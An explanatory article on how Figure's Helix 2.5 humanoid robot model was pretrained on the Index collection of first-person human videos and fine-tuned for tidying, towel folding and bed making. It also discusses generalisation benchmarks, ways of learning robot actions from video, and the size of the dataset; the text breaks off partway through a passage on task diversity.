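# How Figure's Helix 2.5 was trained: pretraining on videos of people, then fine-tuning on household tasks

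## Background: why a robot that works in one home fails in the next

Helix 2.5 is a neural network that controls humanoid robots. The American robotics company Figure released it on 17 September 2026. Figure first trained the network on Index, its own collection of videos of people doing everyday work, and then trained it further, separately for each of three chores: tidying toys, folding towels and making beds. Figure tested the robot in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where the company had collected no training data. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports Figure's result that the robot finished the whole chore in 56% of its attempts, against 8% for an otherwise identical system not trained on the videos.

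Robots had folded towels and made beds before, but mostly in rooms where people had already collected training data. Physical Intelligence (2025) wrote in *π0.5*, its announcement of a competing robot model, that even the impressive demonstrations of recent years typically depended on one specific environment and often used training data from the test scene itself. This dependence comes from how robots learn chores.

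### Learning a chore by imitation

A *policy* is the neural network that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. At each moment, it takes one or more camera images and the current positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a command for where the joints should go next.

The usual way to get a policy is *imitation learning*: a person demonstrates the task, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces the demonstrated actions. Take a towel on a kitchen table. An operator controls the robot remotely (*teleoperation*), perhaps by wearing motion trackers, and folds the towel fifty times. A computer records, at every instant *t*, what the robot's sensors measured, $o_t$, and what movement the operator commanded, $a_t$. Training then changes the network's weights $\theta$, little by little, to shrink the average gap between the policy's output and the operator's command. In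 the simplest version that gap is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_t)$ is the policy's output and $N$ the number of recorded instants. When the camera image shows the gripper above the towel's left edge, the trained policy outputs roughly the command that the operator gave at that point.

Training doesn't give the network a definition of a towel, the formula doesn't measure whether the towel ends up folded, and the recordings show only this table. These gaps matter little as long as the robot folds the same towel on the same table.

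### What changes between two homes

Wistreich, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *MobileVISTA* that when a robot stands a few centimetres to the left, both the camera image and the correct movement change. The old reach now ends beside the towel. In simulation, they trained policies on demonstrations from a single standing position, then displaced the robot at random by up to 3 centimetres and turned it by up to 5 degrees. Average success over four tasks, two of them on a humanoid, was below 45%. An ordinary navigation error can shift a robot this much, even without a move to a new home.

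Some changes do far more damage than others, and the order is a bit surprising. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten *vision-language-action models*, which are policies that take images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The tasks were simulated, with a robot arm, and the researchers altered one kind of condition at a time. Three of the models show the pattern (success rates in per cent):

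| Model | Nothing changed | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Objects rearranged or added | New lighting | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |

π0's score fell by about 15 points when the lighting changed and by 88 when the starting pose changed. Fei and colleagues also tested added clutter and moved targets separately. Several models coped with the clutter but failed when the target object was moved, which suggests that they had learned positions more than objects.

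Newer models largely cope with changes in appearance. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a model named w²VLA loses only 1.6 points under new lighting and 1.1 under a new background. But it loses 21 points when the objects change places, and its score falls from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moves. The camera result is a concern for humanoids because their main cameras are in their heads, so every new bed height or standing position amounts to a moved camera for the policy.

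Cloth is a further problem because, as Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains, a towel has no fixed shape to memorise and no single right place to grip. A thicker towel will also bend and slide differently from a thin one. *FoldBack* (2026) reports that an existing method, MGP-Long, folded trousers in 67% of trials when they lay as they had in the demonstrations. It succeeded in 40% when the trousers were turned by 20 to 30 degrees, though there were only 15 of these trials, and in 37% with garments held out of training. The paper's own method did better, at 60% on the turned trousers and 67% on the new garments, so the weakness is partly due to the method used.

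Making a bed combines all of these. A familiar movement can fail because of the bed's height, the gap along the wall or where a corner of the quilt hangs down, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese press report on Helix 2.5. If floor space is tight, the robot may not be able to stand where it stood in the demonstrations.

Recording new demonstrations in every home would help, but it takes a lot of skilled labour. In *HumDex* (Heng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an operator wearing motion trackers and sensor gloves needed 53 minutes to record 60 attempts at hanging up a towel with a humanoid robot. Fifty of the attempts worked, and the resulting policy succeeded in 19 of 30 trials. A manufacturer would have to repeat the recording and training for each chore and each customer, and, as 爱范儿 notes, the training would only begin after the sale. *Helix*, Figure's announcement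 of its first model of that name, described collecting thousands of demonstrations per behaviour as "prohibitively expensive" given the variety of homes.

A middle way is to record demonstrations in enough different places that a new one is unlikely to differ much from all of them. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tested this with towels. People with hand-held grippers collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, using a different towel in each, and the resulting policy succeeded in 87.5% of trials in eight new places. In the study's two main tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse, adding places and objects helped far more than adding demonstrations in the same place. As the number of places and objects grew, the gap between the policies' scores and a perfect score shrank along a regular curve. Researchers call such a regular relation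 between a model's error and the amount of data, model size or computing power a *scaling law*.

Physical Intelligence found something similar with wheeled robots that tidy homes. After training on about 100 environments, its model performed nearly as well as a version trained with data from the test environment.

In the 2024 experiment, an arm at a table folded a towel in a single movement, left edge over to the right. That is very different from a humanoid walking round a bed. Still, the experiment means that collecting data in each home is a somewhat weak baseline for Figure's approach. A stronger baseline is a varied set of demonstrations from a few dozen places, collected once per chore.

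### Pretraining, and the data that robots lack

Developers of language models face a related problem and deal with it by training in two stages. During *pretraining*, a network learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. *Fine-tuning* then trains it for a specific task on a much smaller and narrower set of examples, such as a few thousand well-answered customer enquiries. Fine-tuning can be short because the network's weights already encode grammar, facts and common phrases. A network that skips pretraining starts from *random initialisation*, meaning its weights are set at random, and has to learn everything from the small set.

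Starting from a pretrained model instead of random initialisation can make a huge difference in robotics too. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* tested this on pouring water, using the same demonstrations each time. The policy scored 0.90 out of 1 when the part that processes images was pretrained on ordinary pictures and then fine-tuned, but 0.03 when that part started from random initialisation. Figure's 8% comes from a policy that started from random initialisation, so it is a low baseline.

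Even a pretrained policy can struggle in new situations if it is fine-tuned on a narrow set of demonstrations. Wistreich and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5, which was extensively pretrained on robot data, on their demonstrations from a single standing position. When the robot stood elsewhere, π0.5 did no better, or only modestly better, in most tasks than a policy without that pretraining.

Many robot policies are built on a *vision-language model*, a network trained on images and text, so they start with some knowledge of what things are and what people call them, but not of how to move. People put text on the internet for their own reasons, but they don't record their joint angles and grip forces when they make a bed. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report by Tencent's technology desk, says Figure built Index because language models could draw on the internet, while robots have no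 collection of recorded behaviour on that scale.

Existing robot datasets are small by comparison. The largest in 2024, Open X-Embodiment, held a little over a million recorded movement sequences from 22 kinds of robot, and its users still had to collect fresh data before deploying a model somewhere new. *RDT2*, which describes a more recent robot model, gathered over 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a hand-held device, equivalent to about fourteen months of continuous recording.

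Datasets of human video could grow much larger. The most useful kind of video is probably *first-person video*, filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing the task, because it shows the hands and the object roughly as a robot's head camera would. But ordinary video contains no robot commands, so researchers have to estimate or replace the missing $a_t$ in the formula above. Human arms and hands also differ from a robot's in proportions, joints and strength, which researchers call the *embodiment gap*. Heng and colleagues report that transferring human motion directly to their humanoid produced inaccurate movements, which often made the manipulation fail.

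### Figure and the earlier Helix models

Brett Adcock founded Figure in 2022, and the company is based in San Jose, California. Figure (2025) reported a valuation of $39 billion after a funding round in September 2025. Its current robot, Figure 03, is 173 centimetres tall, weighs 61 kilograms and can carry up to 20 kilograms, according to Fox. It has cameras in its head and palms, and its fingertip sensors detect forces as small as three grams.

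The first Helix, from February 2025, controlled only the upper body. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters interpreted the scene and the spoken or written request seven to nine times a second. A second network, with 80 million parameters, turned the result into movements of the torso, head, arms and fingers 200 times a second. Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperated robot behaviour and used new data to teach it new chores. To go from sorting parcels to folding towels, for example, the company kept the architecture and added a dataset.

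Helix 02 followed in January 2026 and controlled the whole body, including the legs. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network beneath the other two, which keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the joints a thousand times a second. This network learned in simulation from more than 1,000 hours of human motion data. So Figure was already using data from people, but to teach the robot how a body moves, and it used other data to teach the chores. In the main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 actions. Later videos showed it tidying a living room, and Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two of the robots making a bed and tidying the rest of the room in under two minutes.

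Figure's robots could therefore already make beds and tidy before September 2026, but Helix 02 was limited in where it could do so. Both Fox and 腾讯科技 note that the earlier systems learned from data collected in the places where they were going to work.

Figure had also begun to look for a way around this. In *Project Go-Big*, it announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 residential units, to help build a large pretraining dataset. It also showed robots navigating cluttered rooms after training only on first-person video. However, walking through a room is much easier to copy from a person than folding a towel, because it doesn't use the fingers.

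### What "zero-shot" means here

Adcock (2026) said in announcing Helix 2.5 that the robots were doing tasks in the rented homes "without any new training", but Figure had already taught the robot to make a bed.

In machine learning, *zero-shot* generally means that a model handles a kind of case for which it had no training examples, but authors decide what counts as a kind of case. Figure has used the term in different ways. For the first Helix, it referred to handling unfamiliar objects, and in Project Go-Big it meant that the robot had learned to navigate without any robot data. For Helix 2.5, it applies to new homes and objects but not to new chores.

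The clearest account of the conditions is *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), a Korean developer-forum summary of Figure's write-up. Figure fine-tuned a separate policy for each of the three chores on *task-specific data*, examples of that chore that it had collected outside the 30 homes. It then saved each policy's weights as a single *checkpoint* and used that checkpoint, unchanged, in every home. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces were already in the homes, but Figure brought the toys, towels and bedding. An AI model and then human reviewers had first checked that none of the items Figure brought appeared in the task-specific data.

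That check shows only that the robot hadn't practised on the exact towel used in the test. Index could still contain thousands of similar towels, and Figure presumably hopes it does. Success in a new home also doesn't show that the robot can do a new chore. Wiping a mirror, for example, would need its own task-specific data.

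## How Helix 2.5 is trained, step by step

Task-specific data, such as the towel-folding examples, comes in only towards the end of Helix 2.5's training. 腾讯科技 and *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* both describe Figure's recipe, which runs in this order:

1. Figure sets the weights of a network at random.
2. It pretrains that network on Index and on nothing else. The result is the base model.
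3. It fine-tunes the base model separately for tidying toys, folding towels and making beds, which produces three policies.
4. It saves one checkpoint of each policy and runs that checkpoint, unchanged, in all 30 homes.

### Random weights, then Index alone

A network with random weights produces arbitrary output. No part of it responds specifically to edges, hands or towels, so it has to learn even the most basic visual processing from the Index videos during pretraining.

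"Index alone" rules out both the captioned internet pictures that many robot policies start from and the robot recordings that Figure had gathered for earlier versions of Helix. Taken strictly, it means that the base model's training included no images from a robot's cameras and no commands to a robot's joints. Everything specific to the Figure 03 robot, such as the height of its head and the length of its fingers, then has to come from fine-tuning or from a separate lower-level controller.

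First-person video of people roughly matches what the robot's head cameras record, but it can't supply the kind of data that comes from the robot's palm cameras and fingertip sensors. According to Figure, the network that produced Helix 02's movements used all three. A palm camera is useful when the robot's own hand blocks the view from the head, and a fingertip sensor could help tell whether the fingers are holding one layer of a towel or two. It's unclear from the accounts of Figure's write-up whether Helix 2.5 learns to use the palm cameras and fingertip sensors from the task-specific data or does without them.

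### Three policies from one base model

Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's weights using examples of one chore. In ordinary imitation learning, these adjustments reduce the loss *L*, the average squared difference between the policy's output and the demonstrated command. Figure trained the first Helix with a standard loss of this type to turn camera images and text into continuous movements. It may have done the same for Helix 2.5, since it measures the effect of extra video by the error in predicting the robot's next movement, but the accounts don't give the exact loss.

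A toy example shows how training reduces this loss. Suppose a policy has a single weight, *w*. Its only input is the distance *d* between the robot's hand and the towel's edge, and it outputs *w* × *d*, the distance the hand should move next. The operator covers half the remaining distance each time. The recording has two instants. The operator moved the hand 5 centimetres when it was 10 centimetres from the edge, and 2 centimetres when it was 4 centimetres away.

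Let *w* start at 0.2. The policy outputs 2 centimetres where the operator moved 5, and 0.8 where the operator moved 2, so the loss is

$$L = \frac{(2-5)^2 + (0.8-2)^2}{2} = 5.22$$

Training then works out which way to change *w*. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{dL}{dw} = \frac{2}{N}\sum_t d_t\,(w d_t - a_t) = 10(-3) + 4(-1.2) = -34.8$$

The slope is negative, so increasing *w* reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.005, one update raises *w* by 0.174, from 0.2 to 0.374, and the loss falls to about 0.92. Further updates bring *w* towards 0.5, where the policy copies the operator exactly.

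If pretraining had already brought *w* to 0.45, the loss would be about 0.15 before any fine-tuning. With one weight, pretraining only saves a few steps, because both starting points lead to 0.5. A real policy has millions or billions of weights, and a few thousand demonstrations can't determine them all. Many settings fit the demonstrations equally well, including some in which the hand's movement depends on the colour of the table. The starting weights strongly influence which of these settings training reaches, and the hope is that pretrained weights lead to one that still works on another table.

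Figure fine-tuned the base model separately for each chore, producing three policies whose weights differ from the base model's and from one another's. Each policy is for one chore. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a Chinese press report from 智东西, correctly describes a single pretrained base model applied to three behaviours, but this is easy to misread as one network that can do all three chores. According to 腾讯科技, a robot in Figure's demonstration does all three in one unfamiliar house, so a person or a program must have switched policies between chores.

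With a separate policy for each chore, training on one chore doesn't alter the weights used for another, and the robot doesn't need a way to identify which chore someone wants. But fine-tuning can erase abilities the base model had, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. When the loss covers only towels, training doesn't penalise the network for getting worse at other tasks. The towel policy may therefore have lost a good deal of what the base model learned about handling crockery.

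Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy for the same task. 腾讯科技 reports that Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much adaptation data, even though Figure had trained the Helix 02 policy on data from the place where it was tested. Figure summed this up as half the cost of specifying a behaviour and thirty times the range of deployment. The "thirty times" compares 30 homes with one site. Helix 2.5 differs from Helix 02 in its starting weights as well as its pretraining data, and possibly in its architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the videos. It also doesn't show how much data Helix 2.5 needs to learn a chore, which could be twenty hours or two thousand.

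### One frozen checkpoint per chore

Keeping the weights fixed across all 30 homes rules out learning from the first homes before entering the later ones. How Figure chose the weights also matters, because training usually produces many checkpoints, and luck makes some of them look better than they are. Suppose ten checkpoints each succeed half the time, and a company tests each one 20 times. The luckiest will typically succeed 13 or 14 times, so if the company reported only that checkpoint, it would report a success rate of about two thirds instead of 50%.

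According to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, Figure didn't use performance or recorded behaviour from the test homes to select its checkpoints. If so, the reported success rates aren't inflated by choosing a checkpoint that happened to do well in those homes. Figure must have used some other criterion, perhaps prediction error on held-out data or trials at its own sites, but the accounts don't describe it.

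### What Figure gave up with the vision-language model

Helix 02, by contrast, started as a pretrained vision-language model, which Figure then taught movements using robot data, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a Chinese report on the release and its critics.

The most obvious loss from dropping that start is the ability to understand language. Helix 02 could act on requests like "Carry the bowls to the counter" because its vision-language part connected words to things in the room. A network that starts from random weights and trains only on Index can learn what "bowl" means only if text accompanies the videos. This hardly matters for three fixed chores, since each policy has one job, but it would matter for a household robot that has to understand its owner's requests.

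Helix 2.5 also starts without the general knowledge about objects that a vision-language model gets from internet pictures, which show many things that rarely appear in videos of housework. Suppose a robot is tidying toys from a sofa where someone has also left a remote control. A vision-language model has probably processed thousands of captioned pictures of toys and remote controls. Helix 2.5 has to learn the difference from Index and the toy-tidying examples, or it may put the remote control in the basket.

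Starting from scratch rather than from a vision-language model has plausible advantages, though the accounts give no experiment that measures them. Vision-language models learn from a task that doesn't reward precision about movement. The caption "a hand holding a towel" is equally true whether the fingers are on the hem or three centimetres away, but that difference can determine whether a fold succeeds. Training a network to predict how hands and objects move penalizes it for ignoring that difference. Starting from scratch also frees the developer from the size and structure of someone else's model, such as the large, slow one in the first Helix.

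Starting from random weights and pretraining only on Index has its clearest benefit in making the experiment easier to interpret. If Figure had started with a vision-language model, success in an unfamiliar home might have come from internet pictures of bedrooms. Without that possibility, the comparison with an unpretrained policy measures Index's contribution quite directly.

But an unpretrained policy is a low baseline. The comparison is missing a policy that starts from a vision-language model and is fine-tuned on the same task-specific data. Pretraining on ordinary pictures was enough to make the water-pouring policy work in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, so starting from a vision-language model would presumably also beat 8% in the 30 homes. Such a policy might reach 15% or 50%, and the case for building Index is much stronger if it reaches only 15%.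 Helix 02 can't serve as this baseline because Figure trained it on data from its test location.

A developer could also combine the two approaches by starting from a vision-language model, continuing training on human video and then fine-tuning on each chore. The model might then keep its language ability while learning about movement from the video. The accounts don't report that Figure tried this.

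### Video shows movement but records no commands

A video of a person folding a towel supplies the observations $o_t$ for the imitation loss but not the commands $a_t$. The video shows how far the hand moved, but the command needed to produce that movement also depends on the forces resisting it. When a robot drags a heavy quilt, for example, the quilt pulls back, so a command to move the hand 5 centimetres may move it only 3. To move it the full 5, the robot has to aim further or push harder. The video also doesn't record how hard the person pushed or gripped, or the angles of joints under a sleeve, and a single camera gives only indirect information about depth.

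Researchers have published several ways to train a network on such video anyway. The three main ones differ in whether the network predicts a body position, a code for the change between frames, or a future frame.

### Estimating the pose and mapping it to the robot

The most direct approach is to estimate the missing commands. A separate vision model finds the person's joints in each frame, for example the wrist, the knuckles and the fingertips, and estimates their positions in three dimensions. A second procedure, *retargeting*, then looks for the robot posture that comes closest. In a common form it solves

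$$q_t = \arg\min_{q} \sum_i \lVert f_i(q) - s\,p_{i,t} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert q - q_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is the estimated position of the person's *i*-th joint or fingertip at time *t*, and $f_i(q)$ is the position of the matching point on the robot when its joint angles are *q*. The factor *s* adjusts for the difference in size between the person and the robot. The last term penalizes sudden jumps between time steps, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The resulting joint angles take the place of the command $a_t$, and the rest of training is ordinary imitation learning.

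The embodiment gap can make *s* awkward to choose. If a robot's arms are 10% longer than a person's, setting *s* to 1.1 gives natural-looking gestures. But the towel is still the same size, so the robot's fingers would close beside it. To handle objects, the robot has to put its fingertips where the person's were and adapt its elbow and shoulder to fit. Sometimes no posture allows this.

Errors in the estimates become errors in the training data. Fingers often disappear under cloth during folding and bed-making, and the vision model then has to estimate their positions from what is still visible. Averaging over many videos reduces random errors but not consistent ones. In the one-weight example, if the vision model always overestimates the hand's movement by a fifth, the labels become 6 and 2.4 centimetres instead of 5 and 2. Training then brings *w* to 0.6, where the loss is zero, so a developer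 who looks only at the loss won't notice the error.

Figure has used retargeting before. Helix 02's balance controller, which the company calls System 0, learned from human motion that Figure had mapped onto the robot's joints. This small network of 10 million parameters takes in the state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base, and outputs joint commands. It learned how people move from the human data, and what forces to apply from trial and error in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. Figure varied the physical conditions in these environments so that what the network learned would carry over to real robots. The company says the network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

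That combination suits walking and crouching because simulators handle rigid bodies and floors quite well. A crumpled quilt is much harder to simulate, so filling in the missing forces this way would be harder for Helix 2.5's chores.

### Learning latent actions from pairs of frames

Another approach does without joints and robot commands during pretraining. Training gives one network, the encoder *E*, two successive frames, and the encoder compresses whatever changed between them into a short code $z_t$. A second network, the decoder *D*, gets the first frame and the code and has to reconstruct the second frame:

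$$z_t = E(o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad \min_{E,D} \lVert o_{t+1} - D(o_t, z_t) \rVert^2$$

Researchers keep the code small, for example by limiting it to a few dozen possible values, because if it could hold a whole picture, the encoder would simply copy the second frame into it. Since the decoder already has the first frame, a small code is most useful when it describes what changed. One value may come to mean "the right hand moves left", though nobody assigned it that meaning. The codes are called *latent actions* because they act as commands but don't appear in the recording.

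A policy then learns to predict the code from the first frame alone, by minimising

$$-\log p_\theta(z_t \mid o_t)$$

This loss is 1.39 if the policy gives the correct code a probability of 0.25, and 0.11 if it gives a probability of 0.9. To predict codes well across many videos of towels, the network has to learn what people usually do next with a towel in a given state. Fine-tuning then replaces the part of the network that outputs codes with one that outputs joint commands, and trains it on a smaller set of robot recordings.

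This method doesn't need a vision model to find the fingers, so it can use videos in which they're partly hidden. It also doesn't commit the developer to a particular robot body. Its weakness is that the code describes whatever changes most in the picture. In first-person video, the whole view often changes because the person turns their head. The code also has to account for changes such as a shadow or a dog walking past, while a finger sliding under a hem changes very few pixels. If the code is too small, the encoder may use all of it for the head movement and leave out the finger.

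### Predicting future frames

A network can also learn from video by predicting what comes next. Given the current frame, it has to produce the frame a short time *k* later:

$$\min_\theta \lVert o_{t+k} - F_\theta(o_t) \rVert^2$$

This method is the closest to how language models learn, except that the network predicts video frames instead of words. It needs no labels. To predict well, the network has to represent how a quilt moves when someone pulls a corner, which joint positions or a handful of codes wouldn't capture in much detail.

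This simple form of the loss is known to favour the average of the possible futures, even when that average never occurs. Suppose a hand hovers over the middle of a towel, then moves 5 centimetres left in half of the videos and 5 centimetres right in the other half. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is that the hand stays in the middle, which it never does. In predicted video frames, this produces a blur where the hand should be. Developers therefore often use generative models that pick one of the likely futures, or they predict a compressed description of the frame so that the network doesn't have to reproduce details such as the wallpaper pattern. Imitation learning with a squared loss has the same problem. If half the demonstrators grip the left corner of the towel and half grip the right, the trained policy may reach between the corners.

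A developer can get from predicted frames to robot movements in two ways. The first is to use prediction only for pretraining, then fine-tune the network on robot recordings until it outputs commands. The second is to have the network keep generating frames while the robot works and use them as a plan. A separate *inverse dynamics model* then takes the current frame and the predicted next one, and outputs the command that should lead from the first to the second. Training this model requires recordings with known commands, but they can be of any chore. The drawbacks are that the robot has to generate images fast enough to act on them, and that the images may show a convincing folded towel but leave out a step needed to fold it.

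Some developers avoid the problem by having people work with a hand-held gripper like a robot's, such as the portable device behind *RDT2*. The gripper's position and opening can serve as the robot's command, so little has to be estimated. But developers can't collect this data from ordinary housework, because people have to use the gripper, and the data would be less suitable for a robot with five-fingered hands.

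### What is known about Figure's own method

None of the accounts explains how Figure turned the Index videos into training data. This is the most important gap in the public description of Helix 2.5, because "pretraining on human video" could refer to any of the methods above, and they can fail for different reasons.

Figure's earlier work makes pose estimation a reasonable guess for Helix 2.5. Figure had the tools for retargeting by January 2026, at least for whole-body motion. Before that, in Project Go-Big, it had taught robots to navigate from first-person video, so it already had one way to turn video into movement. For navigation, though, the camera's path through the room is roughly the path the robot should walk, and software can estimate that path without locating the fingers. Pose estimation remains a guess, and a developer with a very large video collection would also have good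 reasons to prefer latent actions or frame prediction, which don't depend on a good view of the hands.

Several other details are also absent from the accounts by 腾讯科技, 极客公园 and the Korean developer forum:

| Detail | What the accounts give | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Nothing | Number of parameters |
| Pretraining video | Relative sizes of four test datasets, from 1 to 8 | Hours of video used |
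| Pretraining objective | Random start, Index only | What the network predicts, and how Figure prepared the videos |
| Task-specific data | Collected outside the 30 homes; half as much as for a comparable Helix 02 policy | Hours, number of places, and whether operators recorded it by teleoperation |
| Language | A separate policy for each chore | Whether the policies take instructions at all |
| Control design | Nothing definite | Whether Helix 02's three levels remain |

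Figure also doesn't say how much computing power it used to train Helix 2.5. Its commitment to spend an initial $3.5 billion on computing doesn't help to estimate the amount, because Helix 2.5 must have been trained on other machines. 极客公园 reports that Figure's partner, Nscale, will begin installing the ones covered by the commitment only in the second half of 2027.

Figure does not say how much task-specific data it used, which is the biggest omission for judging the cost of the approach. If it used ten hours of teleoperation per chore, a company with a base model could add dozens of chores quite cheaply. At a thousand hours per chore, pretraining would have made the robot less dependent on particular homes without making new skills cheap to add. The number of places where demonstrations were recorded also matters, since varied demonstrations can help a policy in new surroundings even without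 any human video.

The control design affects how much of the robot's ability comes from Index. If Figure kept System 0, the robot still benefited from the human motion data and simulated practice used to train it. "Random weights and Index alone" would then describe only the part that sets where the hands and body should go. Fine-tuning would also be much easier, because a slightly wrong posture command wouldn't tip the robot over.

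Because Helix 2.5 doesn't start from a vision-language model, it's also unclear what happened to Helix 02's top level, which was one. Figure could have trained a replacement from random weights, merged that level with the faster network, or left it out because each policy has only one chore to do. The choice affects how large the network can be. Figure ran the first Helix on two graphics processors inside the robot, and on similar hardware, a network that updates the robot's movements 200 times a second has to be much smaller than one that runs only a few times a second.

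## What the Index dataset contains

Figure trained Helix 2.5's base model only on Index, a collection of videos it gathers through a phone app of the same name. Whatever the base model learned about beds, towels and living rooms therefore came from videos that people filmed. In *Introducing Index*, from late August 2026, Figure reported over 16 million uploaded videos, 264,000 app downloads across 108 countries, more than 44,000 weekly users and $15 million paid to contributors. It didn't report the total hours of video, which would be a better measure of the dataset's size than any of these numbers.

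### From Project Go-Big to a phone app

Figure began collecting human video on a large scale in September 2025 with Project Go-Big, a partnership with the property company Brookfield. The first recordings came from people going about their activities in Brookfield homes. Figure could also film in Brookfield's 500 million square feet of offices and 160 million square feet of logistics space. Brookfield also invested in Figure's September 2025 funding round, and Figure planned to use part of the money from that round to collect human video and data from other sensors.

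With this video, Figure taught a robot to walk to places that a person named. The commands included "Walk to the kitchen table" and "Go water the plants", though the robot only had to find its way to the plants. According to Figure, the network turned camera images and language into velocity commands for movement across a floor. Such a command has three parts:

$$u_t = (v_x,\; v_y,\; \omega)$$

Here $v_x$ is the forward speed, $v_y$ the sideways speed and $\omega$ the turning speed. If a person's camera moves 0.6 metres forward and turns 10 degrees to the left in half a second, the matching command is to move forward at 1.2 metres per second and turn left at 20 degrees per second. Figure didn't explain how it obtained its commands, but the camera's path is enough to calculate all three numbers.

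Figure's claim that it used no robot demonstrations applies only to navigation. The network was Helix, which started from a vision-language model and could already control a robot's arms and hands. So the result doesn't show that a network starting from random weights can learn from human video, as Helix 2.5 later did. Figure also didn't report the success rate, the number of test homes or the number of collisions. The demonstration makes it credible that human video can teach a robot where to walk, but without those numbers we can't tell how reliably.

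Teaching a robot to use its hands required far more video, which Figure first tried to buy. The company says vendors couldn't supply enough footage, or the variety and quality it needed. Around the end of April 2026, Figure quietly released its own app, and four months later renamed it Index and launched it publicly on Google Play and the App Store. Figure hasn't said whether the Brookfield recordings became part of Index.

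### Who films, and where

Anyone can sign up as a "Creator", Figure's word for a contributor, and film real tasks at home or at work. Creators cook, clean and do laundry, but also stock shops, serve café guests and work in restaurants, factories, offices and logistics centres. Figure's odder examples include cleaning cat litter and changing a car's oil. The technology writer Koetsier adds in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Bet* that contributors often use body cameras and sensors. It would help to know which sensors, because a head-mounted motion sensor, for instance, would make it easier to separate head movements from hand movements.

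Customers can also book a contributor through the app to help with chores, and Figure will send contributors to businesses too. According to 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026), the contributor films the job in first person.

Booked visits may be especially valuable for training because the visiting worker keeps entering unfamiliar homes and has to find the laundry basket and work out how to get round the bed, which is very close to what Figure wants its robot to do. Someone who films at home every day produces many hours of video in the same few rooms, with the same towels. Figure doesn't say what share of the videos comes from booked visits, and it could be tiny.

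The count of 108 countries is also less informative than it sounds, because it includes any country where someone has downloaded the app, even once. Figure hasn't published how much of the video comes from American homes, or from homes with beds and furniture like those in its tests.

### How much video arrives

In August, the app was processing 30 minutes of uploaded video every second. Over a day, that comes to

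$$30\ \tfrac{\text{min}}{\text{s}} \times 86{,}400\ \text{s} = 2{,}592{,}000\ \text{min} = 43{,}200\ \text{hours}$$

Dividing the hours by 24 gives 1,800 days of continuous video, or about 4.9 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is nearly 22 years of human work. Figure calls it 4.9 years of human work, which assumes that people work around the clock.

This is a lot by the standards of robotics. At its August rate, Index would match the 10,000 hours of demonstrations used in *RDT2* in under six hours. Micro1, a startup that also recruits people to film their chores, receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries, according to Self Employed's *Gig Workers Training Robots*. Index would take in about eight times as much per month.

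By the time Figure released Helix 2.5, the upload rate had risen to about 35 minutes a second. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, gives a new number of weekly users as well. The last two rows below follow from the first two:

| | Late August 2026 | Late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | over 44,000 | over 115,000 |
| Video uploaded per second | 30 minutes | about 35 minutes |
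| Video uploaded per day | 43,200 hours | 50,400 hours |
| Average upload per weekly user | 6.9 hours a week | 3.1 hours a week |

The number of users grew about 2.6-fold in a month, while uploads grew by only a sixth. Perhaps many people tried the app after the public launch but filmed very little. This may not hurt the dataset, since an hour from a new home probably adds more variety than another hour from one already filmed.

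The total number of uploaded hours is unpublished, but the August upload rate gives a rough ceiling. At that rate from the first day, four months of uploads would total about 5.2 million hours. If uploads grew steadily from zero to the August rate, the total would be about 2.6 million hours, and the 16 million videos would average around ten minutes each. The second estimate seems closer to how an app normally grows, but it's still a guess.

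Figure says it is "on a path to 100x" but doesn't specify what will grow a hundredfold. If it means the upload rate, a hundred times August's rate would be 4.3 million hours a day. At 6.9 hours per person per week, that would take more than four million weekly contributors.

### How varied the video is

Figure reports that every 1,000 hours of Index contain 373 unique tasks, 1,146 unique handled objects and 116 unique environments. These counts indicate how varied the data is, which the number of hours doesn't, since most of the hours could show people washing up in similar kitchens. All three counts depend on what Figure treats as a unique task, object or environment, which it doesn't define.

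Take the tasks. "Fold a towel" and "fold a bath towel in thirds" could count as one task or two. Contributors select a task when they submit a video, so Figure may simply have counted the selected labels. Even with a clear definition, the count leaves out how evenly people spread their time. One way to include this is the *effective number* of tasks,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

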